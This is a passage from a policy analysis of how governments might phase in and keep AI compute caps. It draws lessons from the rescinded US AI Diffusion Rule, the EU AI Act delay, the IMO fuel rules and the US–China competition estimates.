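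p × $875 million > (1 − p) × $500 million, so p > 36%

If the lost profit would be $2 billion, p has to exceed 70%.

As the date approaches, a government that doubts its own rule sees that many companies have not prepared. Enforcing the limit would do real damage, so postponing it looks reasonable. Companies that foresee this have even less reason to prepare. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, called time inconsistency, in 1977. In one of their examples, a government says it will not protect a flood plain, to discourage building there. People build anyway because they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist.

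A new government may also be in office by the time a requirement becomes binding and may revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rule. Governments can also move dates earlier, as they did for the CFC phase-out, but this is less common.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a rule that limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. The United States and 18 close allies faced no national limit. China, Russia and some other countries remained largely cut off. Every other country, including Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, got a fixed allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, so the developer's 100,000 chips would have used up two countries' allocations. Small orders did not count toward the allocation,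 and companies that met strict security standards could build larger sites.

A leaked draft of AI export controls would have let approved companies build clusters equal to about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and 320,000 two years later, according to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* (2025). Officials wanted these clusters to stay about 12 months behind the largest in the world. They assumed the largest clusters would grow 2.8-fold a year, or about eightfold over the two years. If the largest clusters had grown fourfold a year instead, the permitted ones would have ended up half as large relative to them as officials intended.

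Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Data-centre operators that had already paid for security audits to qualify for a larger allocation had spent that money early or for nothing, unlike those that had waited.

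Some of this was specific to the rule. An outgoing administration had issued it without a vote in Congress, and the compliance date fell four months into the next president's term. The agency that wrote the rule could therefore withdraw it. A compute cap in a statute would be harder to drop, although a president could still instruct officials to enforce it weakly.

### The EU's delay for high-risk AI

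The EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and AI that controls safety functions in machines.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

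The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. Several member states had also failed to appoint the authorities that would supervise the duties. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties would have started six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the new dates in the table. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review, six days before the first duties would have applied.

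There is little direct evidence of how the delay affected companies that had prepared. Those that had hired compliance staff and documented their systems paid for this work up to 16 months before their competitors had to. Much of the work will still be useful when the duties start, but companies may have to redo parts of it to match the final standards.

The delay also extended an exemption to later systems. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly, and the Commission's proposal moved this cut-off along with the dates. A system that first goes on sale in early 2027 can therefore avoid duties it would have faced under the original timetable. A compute cap that exempted existing models would have the same weakness. If the cap were postponed by 16 months, the example developer could complete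 another 16 runs of 10^26 FLOP that would be exempt from it.

The Commission had a reasonable case, since companies can't follow standards that don't exist. Legislators can avoid this problem with a compute cap by putting a usable counting method in the law, such as the EU's hardware formula with a fixed utilisation rate. Officials could later replace it with a better method, and a delay in writing that method would not delay the cap.

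### Two limits on shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, kept one announced limit and has twice put off a decision on another. In 2008 its members agreed to lower the maximum sulphur content of ordinary marine fuel to 3.5% in 2012 and to 0.5% in 2020. Nobody knew whether refineries could make enough low-sulphur fuel, so the rule required a review by 2018 and allowed a delay until 2025 if the review found that they could not.

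The IMO held the review early. Its official study, published in 2016, found that there would be enough fuel, while a rival study for the oil and shipping industries found that there would not. That October, governments confirmed the 2020 date, which gave refineries and shipowners more than three years of certainty. The limit took effect on time. From March 2020, ships without exhaust-cleaning equipment also could not carry high-sulphur fuel for their own use, so inspectors could detect a breach in port.

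The second measure is the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard that becomes stricter over time and charge ships for emissions above the limits. It would cover ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85% of shipping emissions (PortNews, *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027*, 2026). Governments approved a draft in April 2025 and were due to adopt it that October. But the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed a global fee, and governments then accepted a Saudi motion to delay adoption by a year (WSOC-TV, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*).

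The IMO's Net-Zero Framework was still largely intact in September 2026, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026). By late November, some delegations were arguing that mandatory contributions fell outside the treaty the framework would amend, according to *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (Ship & Bunker, 2026). The IMO then gave the day reserved for the vote on the framework to its regular committee. *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (World Resources Institute, 2026) reports that the talks ended on 4 December without a decision, although most countries supported the core design.

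Talks will resume in April and October 2027. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* reports that a carbon price could now start in 2029 at the earliest, and that the first possible compliance year is 2030. The one-year postponement has therefore grown to at least two years, and countries now disagree about the contents of the measure as well as its date. The United States wants a voluntary reward scheme instead of a carbon price, and Saudi Arabia proposes letting shipowners invest directly in projects that cut emissions. The International Chamber of Shipping, whose members would have to pay the charge, complained that owners need certainty before they invest in ships that use new fuels.

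The sulphur limit was already law when governments reviewed it, so opponents needed a decision to delay it, whereas opponents of the framework only had to prevent one. In the sulphur review, governments also had only one question to settle and two dates to choose from. The comparison is limited because no major power campaigned against the sulphur rule as the United States did against the carbon price. But a compute law could copy the procedure. For example, it could allow a single six-month delay if auditors cannot count chip-hours accurately enough three months before the cap is due to bind, and otherwise keep the date fixed.

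### Changing the numbers without reopening the rule

A government that keeps its announced dates may still need to change its compute limits. If each change requires a new law, opponents get another chance to remove the limits altogether. Several other methods avoid this, and they differ greatly in speed. The last column of the table shows how much algorithmic efficiency would improve during the wait, assuming it triples every year.

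| Method | Example | Wait for a new number | Improvement in algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | The EU's yearly reduction in its emissions cap | None | Already in the formula, if its forecast is right |
| Expert body | The Bank of England's interest-rate committee | About 6 weeks between meetings | 1.1-fold |
| Delegated power | The Commission's power to change the AI Act's compute threshold | 3 to 6 months for objections | 1.3-fold to 1.7-fold |
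| Scheduled review | The FRONTIER Act's review of its threshold | Up to 2 years | ninefold |

A schedule set by a formula is the hardest kind to delay, because the number changes even if officials do nothing. The EU's emissions formula can run for years with few revisions because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much damage one year as the next. But a compute formula depends on a forecast of algorithmic progress, which could be wrong by a factor of two or more within a couple of years.

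Expert bodies can correct such errors. The British government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England's committee changes the interest rate to meet it. A legislature could similarly decide how capable the models under a cap may become and let a committee adjust the number of operations the cap allows. The committee would need access to companies' unpublished research. Companies would lobby its members and would find it harder to plan than under a formula.

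A delegated power lets an agency or the European Commission change a compute threshold within limits set by law. The European Parliament or the Council can block a change to the AI Act's threshold within three months, or six if they extend the period. A less committed government can usually use the same power to relax the rule.

Scheduled reviews are too slow for setting the level of a cap. They suit questions that change less often, such as whether to count operations or chips. Even a yearly review would let a cap become too loose between revisions. Anthropic proposed yearly reviews for the thresholds in its June 2026 framework, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic also wants to replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds eventually.

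The leaked draft of the Diffusion Rule contained another kind of formula, one that needed no forecast. The draft required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted any that were less powerful than the best openly available model. The exemption makes sense for exports, because there is little point in withholding a model when anyone can download a better one. But if the same formula capped training, any foreign company could loosen the limit by publishing a stronger model.

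For a quantity that can change severalfold in a year, the best arrangement is probably a formula that an expert body can adjust within fixed bounds. The law could lower the cap threefold a year by default and let the experts choose any rate from twofold to sixfold. A developer allowed to run all its chips for 29 days this year would then know that next year's limit would be between five and 14 days. The experts could tighten the cap on their own authority, but only the legislature could stop the reductions.

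### Whether a slowdown would help China

Fear of losing to foreign competitors can lead a government to abandon a schedule, whatever its procedures. When the Diffusion Rule was still a draft, companies including Nvidia and Oracle argued that it would drive other countries to buy Chinese chips. According to an article in Transformer, this was unlikely because Chinese chips were worse and in short supply, and none of the 50 leading AI clusters used them. The argument about foreign competition is stronger against a cap on training, because a cap would directly slow American developers.

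In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated how an American slowdown would affect Chinese companies. It put them six to seven months behind the Americans, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. It calls this following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation, buying datasets once they become cheaper, picking up research ideas and stealing secrets.

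The estimate has two main parts:

- Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. It dates models by their public release, so ChinaTalk thinks the true gap may be two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally first.
- The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, worth a lead of about 13 months. It thinks that distillation wins back about 6.5 of these.

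ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' compute, or their use of AI in research, would shrink the American lead over China but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models would shrink it less. If American companies waited six months longer to release each model, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the lead might even grow. The United States could therefore regulate without first reaching an agreement with China. mtslive, in *America First*, notes that people sometimes argue both that China copies American models and that it would overtake the United States during a slowdown, although the first claim weakens the second.

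The growth rates used for the cap allow a rough check. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold, and a 16-fold advantage is worth:

ln 16 ÷ ln 12 = 1.1 years, or about 13 months

This matches the estimate by the Institute for Progress. Capping research at 15% of a company's compute, down from 66%, would reduce the US advantage from 16-fold to 3.6-fold. A 3.6-fold advantage is worth about six months. If Chinese companies won back half of that lead by drafting, the United States would be about three months ahead. If they won back the full 6.5 months, they would draw level. The calculation assumes that Chinese companies keep their current research share and that the cap does not slow algorithmic progress. It supports ChinaTalk's conclusion, but only by a small margin.

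One objection to the estimate is that Chinese companies may be better at getting results from little compute. ChinaTalk doubts this, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and American companies can adopt the Chinese methods too. Another objection is that American companies are making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, China would gain less from following, and a slowdown would be safer. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures, and a coding model's actions remain visible to its users even when its reasoning is hidden.

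Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative site, argues that a slowdown is impossible because American law would not bind Chinese companies. It cites a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that scored only 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. A single index is weak evidence of the overall gap, but it shows the gap may be much smaller for some tasks. Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a four-to-eight-month lead was also more cautious.

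A law could address this uncertainty by stating in advance how small the lead must become before officials may loosen the cap, and who measures it. Companies would then have less to gain from warning about China shortly before each deadline. The body that measures the lead would need to test unreleased American models, since comparing only public models would understate the lead.

### What Amodei asks of legislation

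Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants legislation to slow AI development without stopping it. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He puts the Chinese gap at six to 12 months, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. His essay of 30 November 2026 sets out five principles for a federal law:

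- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- For a set period, companies could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.
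- An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that exceed them without adequate safeguards.

The waiting period comes closest to a phased limit. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and the agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If the example developer trained each model in a 29-day run and used it to help design the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce the number of generations from 12 a year to three or four. Better algorithms weaken a limit measured in FLOP but not one measured in days, so officials would have to revise the waiting period less often. They would still need evaluators inside the company to confirm that researchers were not using the model early.

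For the fifth principle, Amodei considered a cap on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, but he prefers blocking models by capability, according to UA.News. The agency could update its thresholds without a new law. But companies would have no published schedule to plan around, and a government that opposed the policy could appoint officials who set lenient thresholds. A developer could only forecast whether a planned model would exceed a threshold, as with a perplexity limit. thezvi supports the testing and risk assessments but doubts that they would constrain a company that treated them as a formality.

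Amodei also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law. He supports three bills on export controls, including the Chip Security Act, to protect the American lead. Anthropic has argued separately that the lead depends on keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies and curbing distillation.

The compute threshold in legislation proposed by Anthropic may already be out of date. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that the company's sample legislation defines frontier models as those trained with 10^25 FLOP, although the largest models now use about 10^27, and fears that the law would burden smaller companies. Anthropic's June framework uses the same threshold but covers only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. These financial tests would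 exclude most small developers even if the compute threshold never changed.
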